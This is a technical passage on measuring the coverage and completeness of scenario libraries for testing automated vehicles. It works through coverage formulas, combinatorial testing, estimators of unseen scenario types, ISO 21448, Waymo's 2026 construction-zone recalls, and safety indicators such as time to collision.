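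$$\text{tag-based coverage} = \frac{1}{pq}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\min(N_{ij},\,n)}{n}.$$

Each pairing is one cell of a table, and the formula averages how full the cells are. For example, a small library might have two categories and three tags:

| | Rain | Vehicle at left | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Braking by the car ahead | 0 | 25 | 7 |

If one example per cell is enough, five of the six cells are full and coverage is 83%. If each cell needs ten, the calculation is

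$$\frac{10 + 4 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 7}{60} = \frac{41}{60} \approx 68\%.$$

The 25 examples of braking with a vehicle on the left count as ten, so a surplus in one cell can't make up for a shortage in another. With a requirement of 100 examples per cell, the same library would score about 10%.

The choice of tags matters just as much. Without the rain tag, the library would score 100% at one example per cell and 77.5% at ten. A manufacturer whose ODD excludes rain would be entitled to omit that tag, since the tags are supposed to follow from the ODD. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp suggest taking the tags from ISO 34504 if the ODD description follows ISO 34503. No such source exists for $n$. One example shows only that the library contains the combination, and many more are needed to estimate how speeds and gaps vary within it.

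The formula counts each tag separately, so it can miss gaps in combinations of tags. The library above has twelve cut-ins in rain and ten at night, but it may have none on a rainy night. Some combinations are impossible, such as the review's example of rain inside a tunnel, and others are rare, such as cut-ins on single-lane roads. Keeping these cells in the denominator makes a thorough library look deficient, but if engineers remove them, someone has to judge which combinations are impossible and which are merely rare.

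### Measuring how much of a recording is used

The other three formulas compare the extracted scenarios with the recording they came from. A low result may mean the library lacks a category for something that happened on the road.

Time-based coverage uses the set $\mathcal{T}$ of all recorded instants and the number $M(t)$ of scenarios under way at instant $t$:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{T}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\min\bigl(n, M(t)\bigr).$$

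Suppose that in one minute of driving, the recording car follows another car for 45 seconds, and a third car cuts in during the last 5 of those seconds. At least one scenario is under way for 45 of the 60 seconds, so coverage is 75% for $n=1$. For $n=2$, full coverage requires two simultaneous scenarios at every instant, and coverage is 42%.

Actor-based coverage counts road users instead of seconds. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of relevant road users, for instance all those that came within 50 metres, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of those with a role in at least one scenario, then

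$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{A}}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

A car counts as covered even if it had a role for one second and then drove alongside for a minute. Actor-over-time coverage corrects for this. Suppose there are $m$ relevant road users, and road user $a$ was relevant at $r_a$ recorded instants and part of at least one scenario at $s_a$ of them. The formula averages the shares:

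$$\text{actor-over-time coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\frac{s_a}{r_a}.$$

For example, suppose one car is within 50 metres for 10 seconds and has a role throughout, while another is within 50 metres for 20 seconds but has a role only during its 5-second cut-in. Actor-based coverage is 100% because both cars have a role at some point. Actor-over-time coverage is 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%.

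All three figures are easy to inflate. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp point out that two categories as vague as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would bring time-based coverage to 100%. False detections also raise the result and missed ones lower it, so less accurate detection software can produce a higher figure than more accurate software.

### One data set, several coverage figures

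The same three researchers tried their formulas on HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each recorded vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and assumed that it could detect others within 100 metres. After they dropped vehicles with very short tracks, 109,986 data sets remained, one per ego vehicle. Their software extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from these data sets. The most common category, following a vehicle that cruises in the same lane, had 102,308 scenarios, while cut-ins had 2,992 and merging into an occupied lane had 819.

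The 18 tags gave 180 cells. The cell with the fewest scenarios had 12, so tag-based coverage was 100% when each cell needed at least ten scenarios. Based on the published counts, coverage falls to 96.6% when each cell needs a hundred and to about 88% when each needs a thousand.

Time-based coverage of the same data was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the recorded time, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. The researchers noted that one more category, for an ego vehicle with no leading vehicle, would bring the figure to 100%, so coverage would rise without any new recording.

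The extra category would also slightly reduce tag-based coverage. One of the 18 tags is for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, which cannot occur in a scenario with no leading vehicle. At least one of the 198 cells would therefore always be empty, so coverage could not exceed 99.5%.

The actor-based results depended on which vehicles counted as relevant. Coverage was 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres. It was lower at 15 metres because, in a traffic jam, that area includes the vehicle in front of the one being followed, and none of the ten categories gives that vehicle a main role. Including neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind lowered coverage much further.

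All of these figures are correct, and someone describing the database could quote any of them as its coverage. The 100% figure for tags is based on 18 tags that describe the type, position, speed and movement of surrounding vehicles. None of them concerns weather, light or road layout, so a library could reach full coverage on this list without a single scenario in the rain. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp left open what level of coverage is sufficient.

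Urban traffic is harder to sort into a few categories. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented each traffic scene as a network of road users (nodes) linked by relations such as "leading" or "opposite". They searched recordings from American cities and simulated traffic for 18 hand-defined patterns, which covered 62% of the nodes. As with HighD, adding patterns would raise the figure, and they left the automatic detection of new ones for later work.

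### Dividing parameter ranges into cells

The ranges in a logical scenario are continuous, so engineers have to divide them into bins to calculate grid coverage. Each combination of bins is a cell, and grid coverage is the share of cells with at least one test. The cut-in from Menzel's example has four parameters, so dividing each into ten bins gives 10,000 cells.

Coverage depends heavily on bin width. Five bins per parameter give only 625 cells, so 625 well-placed tests reach 100% coverage. The same tests cover 6.25% of the ten-bin grid. With wide bins, tests can miss a dangerous region inside a cell that counts as covered, but narrow bins require so many tests that full coverage becomes impractical.

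Engineers can also shrink the denominator by removing irrelevant cells. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. If $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of cells that remain, coverage is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|}.$$

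The grid had 192,000 cells, and 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data fell into 6,455 of them, or 3.36%. The next step removed cells in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically or could not reach the same altitude in time. That left 76,416 cells, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the cells covered originally were irrelevant to a collision, so the lower figure is more useful. The method also lists the uncovered cells, from which engineers can write new tests.

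An earlier step had a much larger effect. The researchers reduced the grid from 55.3 million cells to 192,000 by giving two variables a single bin each. One was the other aircraft's vertical speed, which their scenarios held constant, so the 2.62% figure does not reflect any gaps in testing aircraft that climb or descend at other rates.

The cut-in scenario can be reduced in a similar way. If the car that cuts in is faster than the vehicle under test and keeps its speed, the gap grows. These cases make up about 39% of the speed ranges in Menzel's example, and removing them would raise the coverage of 2,500 tests in the remaining cells from 25% to about 41%. Removing them would be reasonable if the other car never brakes in the suite. But in real traffic, a driver may overtake, cut in and then brake hard, so the excluded cells would contain some of the most dangerous cases.

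Other researchers measure volume instead of using bins. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the fraction of the parameter space, by volume, in which engineers have verified safety. A single test is a point with no volume, so this approach needs an argument that extends each result to the surrounding region. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) provides one for braking. If a car needs at least as much distance to stop from a higher speed as from a lower one, a safe stop from 100 km/h in front of an obstacle also proves safety from every lower speed at the same distance. A few tests can then represent whole intervals. The argument may not hold for a system that switches to different software below 60 km/h, because the car might then need more distance to stop from a lower speed than from a higher one.

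The limits of the space can also be uncertain. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) estimates them from the test suite under evaluation, so an empty region is a gap only relative to the scenarios already in the suite. The paper acknowledges that a measure independent of the suite would need absolute limits, for instance from an operational design domain (ODD). Otherwise, two manufacturers with different suites would calculate coverage with different denominators.

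### Covering combinations

Some methods count each parameter separately. By that measure, ten tests could cover all ten bins of all four cut-in parameters and score 100%, although they would fill only 0.1% of the grid. Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, lies between these extremes. It requires every combination of values for any $t$ parameters to occur in at least one test. With $k$ parameters of $v$ values each, the number of combinations in the denominator is

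$$\binom{k}{t}v^t.$$

Consider a cut-in with four conditions that are either present or absent: rain, darkness, a lorry as the vehicle cutting in, and another vehicle at the left. Testing everything would take 16 tests. There are six pairs of conditions, each with four combinations, so two-way coverage has a denominator of 24. Five tests are enough to cover them all:

| Test | Rain | Darkness | Lorry | Vehicle at left |
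|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. The suite therefore has 100% two-way coverage, but it covers only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations (62.5%) and 5 of the 16 complete combinations (31%). No test includes all four difficulties at once, and none includes rain on its own.

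"Two-way coverage" has more than one definition. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with four tests of four yes-or-no variables. The tests include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so coverage is 79%. A stricter definition counts a pair of variables only if all four combinations of their values are tested. Two of the six pairs meet that condition, so coverage is 33%.

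The reduction in tests grows with the number of parameters. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows 13 tests that cover every three-way combination of ten yes-or-no parameters, whereas exhaustive testing would take 1,024. Large suites that weren't designed to cover combinations may still have gaps. Kuhn and colleagues measured 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables and found that the tests covered all combinations of values for only 82% of the pairs of variables.

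The argument for small values of $t$ comes mainly from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. There is less evidence from driving, but it is encouraging. One study on a NIST list tested driver assistance systems using scenarios selected by interaction coverage. This greatly reduced the testing effort and remained effective at detecting faults that the researchers had planted in the software.

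*ComOpT* (2021) uses combinatorial coverage to choose the broad outline of each scenario. After each scenario, its program looks for the one that would add the most new pairs of conditions. One such scenario might be a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the method found many failures in Apollo, an openly available automated driving system. The survey also describes three-way combinatorial tests of lane changes.

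Covering every pair of parameter values is a weak guarantee for a manoeuvre like the cut-in, in which the danger comes from at least three parameters together. With ten values each for the two speeds, the gap and the duration, as few as 100 tests can include every pair. The suite would then contain a fast vehicle under test with a slow car ahead, and a slow car ahead with a short gap, but possibly no test with all three. The two speeds and the gap have 1,000 combinations, and each test includes only one of them, so three-way coverage would require at least 1,000 tests. Mühlenstädt and Bause write that coverage arguments in practice usually consider single factors or combinations of two or three.

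### Weighting by exposure

All the measures so far treat a rare cell and a common one alike. Stefani and colleagues warn that this can direct testing effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur. The alternative is to weight each item by its exposure. If item $i$ occurs $w_i$ times per hour of driving, and $c_i$ is 1 when the library includes it and 0 when it does not, weighted coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

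In the HighD counts, three of the ten categories (following a cruising vehicle, overtaking and being overtaken) make up 76% of the extracted scenarios. A library that included only these three would have an unweighted coverage of 30% and a weighted coverage of 76%.

The same weighting can hide serious omissions. A library with no cut-ins, no cut-outs and no lane changes by the ego vehicle would lack four of the ten categories, so its unweighted coverage would be 60%. Those four categories account for less than 4% of the scenarios, so its weighted coverage would be 96%. The library would represent most of what happens on a motorway but omit much of what a motorway system needs to handle safely. A manufacturer that reports weighted coverage should therefore also report the unweighted figure, or include the severity of possible harm in the weights.

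The weights also depend on the unit of exposure, which can be events per hour, distance driven or time spent in a situation. Following another car usually lasts much longer than a cut-in, so it gets relatively more weight when exposure is measured by time instead of by number of events. Where nobody has measured the rates, engineers may use the exposure classes of ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. The review by de Gelder and colleagues describes these classes as about a factor of ten apart, which is too coarse to distinguish 80% coverage from 90%.

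A related measure compares the mix of scenarios in a test suite with the mix on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides operating conditions into categories and compares the two distributions. Such comparisons can reveal differences that simple coverage misses. Mühlenstädt and Bause found a vehicle leaving the lane ahead at an intersection in 8.2% of real scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones (about six of 2,050), although both data sets cover the pattern if one example is enough.

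### Automating the labels

Calculating coverage from recordings requires labelling what happens in them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At that rate, the 90,000 short scenes in their study would take at least 15,000 hours. SCOUT, developed at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automates the labelling by predicting which of 68 types of conflict are present in each scene, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. The types come from a large American study of human drivers.

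The researchers trained SCOUT in two stages. They first used 8,000 of 10,000 labelled scenes to adapt a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. That model processed a few frames from each of the other 80,000 scenes and output yes or no for every conflict type. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce these outputs from sensor features that the car's software had already computed, so it does not have to process the video again.

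SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80 on 2,000 scenes held back for testing, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual conflicts that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, while the larger model took 69.4 seconds. At SCOUT's speed, processing 90,000 scenes would take about 180 hours.

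A mostly automated program designed by experts produced the original 10,000 labels, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as human judgements. The score of 0.80 therefore mainly measures agreement with that program. The remaining errors matter most for rare events, where coverage is hardest to achieve. If a conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes and the software wrongly reports it in one scene in a thousand, it will add about 90 false examples to a cell that should hold 10. The cell would look well covered even if the software had missed every real case.

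Nuro also fills gaps in its data with synthetic scenes. An article in *Scenario Coverage* by three of its staff, Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026), shows one generated from a written description for a condition the data lacked. Such a scene makes it possible to test the condition, but provides no evidence of how often it occurs.

### When two manufacturers' percentages are comparable

Suppose manufacturer A reports 95% coverage of its ODD, with 38 of the 40 cells on its list covered, and manufacturer B reports 80%, with 80 of 100 covered. A's system works only on dry motorways in daylight, while B's also works at night and in rain. B has tested more than twice as many conditions but has the lower percentage. Even if B's list contains all 40 of A's cells, the percentages don't show who tested dry daytime motorways more thoroughly, since B may have covered anywhere from 20 to 40 of those cells.

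The comparison needs a common denominator, with the same categories, tags, bins and number of examples per cell, restricted to conditions that both ODDs include. Ideally, a regulator or other independent body would fix these before seeing either manufacturer's results, and would also decide which cells to exclude as impossible. Otherwise each manufacturer could choose definitions that suit its own data, as the HighD figures show. If the percentages are weighted, the weights must come from the same traffic, because cut-ins may be far more common on one country's motorways than on another's.

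Both manufacturers must also mean the same thing by "covered". One may count a cell as covered once its library contains a suitable scenario, while the other may count it only after running a test. Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered cell is one the tests have exercised, even if the system behaved badly there. Manufacturers should count simulation tests separately from track tests, and recorded scenarios separately from synthetic ones. If software assigns the labels, both should use the same program, or at least publish their programs' error rates for rare categories.

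Two manufacturers that use identical definitions and both report 90% coverage may still have left different cells empty. One may have no cut-ins on rainy nights, and the other may have no lorries overtaking in sunshine. A regulator would therefore learn more from the table of cells than from the percentage.

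## Whether a scenario library can be complete

A scenario library can reach 100% coverage of an incomplete list of tags. The tags applied to HighD, for example, left out the weather. If a motorway library's tags left out roadworks, the library could reach full coverage without including any scenario in which cones close a lane.

Completeness concerns whether the list itself is adequate. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, call a way of dividing traffic into categories sufficiently complete if it adequately captures every driving situation relevant to a given use. They treat completeness as a yes-or-no property, whereas coverage is a quantity, so in their terms a library that covers 80% of a list cannot be called 80% complete.

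Which details are relevant depends partly on the system. Radar cannot detect colour, as Glasmacher and colleagues point out, so a library that ignores vehicle colour can still be complete for a radar-only system. For a camera system, the colour of a white lorry against a bright sky could matter a great deal. The same library may therefore be complete for one manufacturer and incomplete for another.

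### From a full library to a safe car

Put simply, the case for relying on a library is that it contains every relevant scenario, the system passes them all, and the system is therefore safe. The conclusion needs more premises than that:

1. The library contains every relevant category of scenario.
2. The tests represent everything that can vary within each category.
3. The system passes every test.
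4. A system that passes a test also behaves acceptably in the same situation on the road.
5. The roads, the traffic and the software stay as they were during the tests.

Nobody can confirm that a scenario library includes every category by inspecting the library alone, because nothing in it shows which categories are missing. The evidence has to come from outside the library, for example from new recordings or another team's analysis.

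The claim about variation is false if taken literally. Speeds and gaps are continuous, so no finite set of tests can include them all, which is why Glasmacher and colleagues apply completeness only to categories. Tests can support a weaker claim. If an engineer draws 10,000 cut-ins at random from their distribution on the road and the system passes every one, the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles gives 95% confidence that the system would fail fewer than 3 in 10,000 cut-ins. But at two cut-ins an hour, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would encounter 60,000 cut-ins daily. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 18 failures a day, though not all would be crashes.

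Testers can see whether the system passes, but even a perfect record can mislead. If engineers keep changing the software until it passes a fixed library, the result mostly shows that they have fixed the failures in that library. Passing scenarios the engineers have never seen would be better evidence.

Whether a pass carries over to the road depends on how realistic the test is and how demanding the pass criterion is. Roads and traffic also change. Glasmacher and colleagues note that new types of road user and new road layouts can make a complete set of categories incomplete, so someone has to keep comparing the set with new data.

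A manufacturer does not need a complete library if the situations its tests miss contribute little risk. It therefore helps to know how much of real driving falls outside the library, which statisticians have ways of estimating.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. If $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in $n$ observations, then

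$$P(\text{next observation is a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If software has sorted 10,000 recorded events into types, and 40 of the types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because an event picked at random from the 10,000 has a 0.4% chance of being of a type that doesn't occur among the other 9,999. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with all 10,000.

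The 0.4% is a share of future events. It could consist of a few dozen unseen types or of many hundreds, and it could be harmless or deadly. To estimate the number of types, Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a master's thesis written with TNO, borrowed methods that biologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. One of them, by Chao and Lee, builds on the Good–Turing figure:

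$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{\hat{C}} + \frac{n(1-\hat{C})}{\hat{C}}\,\gamma^2, \qquad \hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of types seen so far, and $\gamma$ measures how unequal their frequencies are (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Suppose the 10,000 events belong to 300 types. If all types were equally common, $\gamma$ would be zero and the estimate would be 301, so about one type would be missing. With $\gamma = 1$ the estimate is 341, and with $\gamma = 3$ it is 663. Driving has a few very common types and many rare ones, so $\gamma$ is probably large. It is also hard to estimate, because it depends partly on types nobody has seen. Celin therefore first tried the estimators on part of the StreetWise data for which the correct answer was known.

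These methods assume that events are independent, that they come from the same traffic the car will meet later, and that software can detect when an event fits no existing type. All three assumptions can fail. If fifty recording cars pass the same closed lane in one evening, the library gains fifty records of one event. The type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate of what is missing is too low. Recordings made in summer cannot show how many types of event occur in snow. And if the software forces every event into a familiar category, $f_1$ soon falls to zero even if new types keep occurring.

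Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approached the problem from the other end. They asked how much driving a team must record to be confident that it has met every type. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of coupons that come at random. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of events, the chance of having met every type after $n$ events is approximately

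$$\prod_i \left(1 - e^{-np_i}\right).$$

With 100 equally common scenario types, a team needs about 760 events to have a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once. If one type occurs only once in 100,000 events, the team needs about 300,000 events for the same chance.

This approach works only if someone can supply the values of $p_i$. Celin notes that Hauer and colleagues' stopping rule relies on prior knowledge of how scenarios are distributed. To know how common the rarest scenario type is, a team must already know that the type exists. The team can instead assume a minimum frequency, but then it has no assurance about any rarer type.

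Checking for saturation needs fewer assumptions at the start. Analysts plot the number of scenario types found, or the distribution of a parameter, as the data grow, and stop collecting when more data hardly change the result. Glasmacher and colleagues tried this on inD, a set of 13,499 trajectories that drones recorded at four urban junctions in Germany. The number of scenario types and the distributions of parameters such as the other road user's starting speed both levelled off clearly, though they needed different amounts of data.

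A flat curve at four junctions is evidence only about those junctions, and the curve might start climbing again at a fifth that has trams. Saturation is also a poor guide to extremes. A set of 10,000 cut-ins gives an accurate median gap, but it contains only about five cut-ins of a kind that occurs once in 2,000, so chance alone could easily change the estimated frequency of that kind by half. A curve can also look almost flat while new types keep appearing. If the number of types grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, every doubling of the data adds the same number of new types, but the end of the curve still looks almost flat on an ordinary plot.

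### Rare events that add up

Developers commonly drive until the car meets an unexpected situation, fix the problem and drive on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why this may not make the car safe enough. The method works if a limited number of unexpected situations account for most of the risk. It may not work if their distribution has a heavy tail, with a vast number of types that are each extremely rare but together fairly common.

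Two hypothetical fleets each meet one surprise per 10,000 miles. After each fleet has driven 10 million miles, its engineers fix every type of surprise it met.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 1 million |
| Frequency of each type | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types left after the fixes | Almost certainly none | About 999,000 |
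| Remaining rate of surprises | Close to zero | 99.9% of the original rate |

If one surprise in 1,000 were fatal, fleet B would have ten deaths from surprises per 100 million miles, about nine times the death rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A year of diligent repairs would barely lower fleet B's rate.

Koopman's argument depends on how heavy the tail is. A company could investigate this by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its log of surprises. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type would be close to zero in fleet A and close to 100% in fleet B, where nearly every surprise would be the only one of its type.

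The answer also depends on how well the system generalises. A car that stops for any large object in its lane does not need separate fixes for a sofa and a fallen ladder, so one fix may cover thousands of rare scenario types. Waymo's crash record includes crashes in situations nobody anticipated, so it limits how much injury rare scenarios can be causing on the roads its cars have driven so far. It is much weaker evidence about new cities or about deaths.

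### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs although no component has broken, for instance because a camera misinterprets glare or the designers failed to foresee a situation. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3, which the 2019 version of the document called "unknown unsafe", contains the harmful scenarios that the developers have not identified. A scenario moves to area 2 when a road test reveals it, and to area 1 after a successful repair. The standard requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that area 3 is empty.

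Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, differs between manufacturers because it depends on what each company knows and how its system behaves. Two systems that pass the same suite have both handled the known hazards in it, but one may have far more unknown hazards than the other.

Restricting the ODD is one of four main ways to reduce the risk from scenarios missing from the library. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator. A narrow restriction like this helps only with a hazard the company has already identified. A broad one, such as keeping off motorways altogether, also removes hazards that nobody has thought of, but it limits the service much more.

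A second way, which Koopman also recommended, is for the car to detect that it has reached its limits. This is difficult because software that fails to detect a row of cones may also fail to detect its error.

A car that detects a problem needs a safe fallback. Stopping may be harmless in a side street but dangerous in a motorway lane at 100 km/h, so the fallback needs its own test scenarios.

Finally, the company can monitor its cars after release and fix what goes wrong. This exposes the public to each new hazard at least once, and the fix may not work. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

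### An attempt to argue completeness

Glasmacher and colleagues tried to turn the claim that "the set of categories is complete" into an argument others could check. They used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram common in safety cases. The diagram starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives the reason the smaller claims would establish the larger one, and continues down to evidence.

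Their main addition was to state a counter-hypothesis for each step and look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. For example, one of the smaller claims is that the list of "base scenarios" is complete, and the counter-hypothesis is that some are missing. A base scenario is an elementary interaction between the ego vehicle and one other road user, such as following it through a left turn.

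They tested whether the list was complete in two ways. First, they derived it from an ontology by combining abstract properties of traffic, so a scenario could be missing only if the ontology lacked a property. Second, they searched the inD recordings for moments that fitted no base scenario. Their software found 59,253 instances of base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings. Because vague categories can inflate time-based coverage, they also required every category to have a positive definition, which rules out a catch-all such as "non-vehicles".

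This is a stricter test than a coverage percentage, and it shows where a critic could attack the argument. But the evidence is thin, because Glasmacher and colleagues say that inD is far from complete for any reasonable ODD, and finding no counterexample at four junctions does not show that none exists elsewhere. They also assumed a generic system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and excluded perception problems. They left detailed evidence about the other layers of a scenario, including temporary changes such as roadworks, for future work.

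### The Waymo construction closures

Waymo's Level 4 driverless cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on American freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software of all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one.

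The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones and a car that appeared to try to get round a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

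A scenario missing from Waymo's library cannot explain the autumn incidents, because Waymo had already described freeway closures in a recall report and written software to handle them. It is not publicly known whether the library contained suitable closures before April.

A missing variation is more plausible. The tests of the June update may have included many closures but not the layouts that the cars encountered in October. A closed ramp with signs looks quite different from a row of cones that a car can drive between, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances".

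There is also evidence that cars responded wrongly to hazards they had detected. The July recall report attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else, adding more closures to the library would help only if the tests also included the other hazard. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November filing again mentions both improper recognition and a failure to avoid closed lanes. The flood case is clearer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed for the water and then drove into it, so it had evidently detected a hazard and responded wrongly.

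The errors at closures most likely came from some mixture of untested variations and wrong priorities. The two are hard to separate, because if an error appears only when a closure coincides with another hazard, the tests also missed that combination. The public record does not show how many of the cars failed to recognise the closure, what the unusual circumstances were, or which tests the June update passed before its release. It also lacks the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or tell whether the June update reduced it.

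Even the dates are uncertain. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, while the recall filing says three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The difference matters because Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to keep its cars out of closed lanes. If the filing is right, that update did not prevent the entries either.

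According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it reopens the freeways to them. If "reliably" meant entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no entries to show this with 95% confidence. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same night would provide little more evidence than one car, because their encounters would not be independent.

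## Performance indicators and pass criteria

To check whether Waymo's cars "reliably" handle construction zones, someone must first decide what to measure and which results are good enough. Engineers call the measured quantity a key performance indicator (KPI). The pass criterion is the rule that determines which KPI results pass.

The term KPI (key performance indicator) covers three different things. Some KPIs describe a single run of a scenario, such as how close the car came to a collision. Others count events across a fleet, such as crashes per million miles. The rest check an assumption in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A system can do well on the first kind and poorly on the second, for example if it passes every cut-in test by a wide margin but cars in the fleet often brake for shadows.

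### Measuring a single scenario

Suppose a vehicle under test is travelling at 100 km/h when a car moves towards its lane, 25 metres ahead, at 60 km/h. The gap $d$ closes at the difference between the two speeds, $v_e - v_o$, which is 40 km/h or 11.1 m/s. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by this closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_e - v_o} = \frac{25}{11.1} \approx 2.25\ \text{s}.$$

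*Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines time to collision (TTC) in much the same way for emergency braking systems. The formula assumes that neither car changes speed. Two cars doing 100 km/h, 5 metres apart, have no TTC because the gap is not closing, yet the car behind would cover those 5 metres in 0.18 seconds. TTC also leaves out severity. A gap of 2.5 metres that closes at 4 km/h gives the same 2.25 seconds, but the collision would at worst dent a bumper.

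Testers often use the lowest time to collision (TTC) in a run as the score, but this value depends on both the difficulty of the scenario and the behaviour of the car. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) found this when they compared simulated drivers in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. Drivers that braked only in an emergency had low minimum TTCs even in cut-ins that were not very challenging, while a driver that braked early and hard made cut-ins where a collision was barely avoidable look much easier.

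At junctions, where paths cross, testers can use post-encroachment time (PET). If the first road user leaves the crossing area at time $t_1$ and the second reaches it at $t_2$, then

$$\text{PET} = t_2 - t_1.$$

A car that reaches a crossing 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian has left its path has a post-encroachment time (PET) of 1.2 seconds, whether it arrives at 10 km/h or 60 km/h. PET does not show whether the driver had to brake hard to avoid the pedestrian. If the car stops short of the crossing area, it has no PET, so an emergency stop can be missing from the results.

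Required deceleration, by which some engineers sort cut-ins, also assumes that the other car keeps its speed:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_e - v_o)^2}{2d} = \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 25} \approx 2.5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

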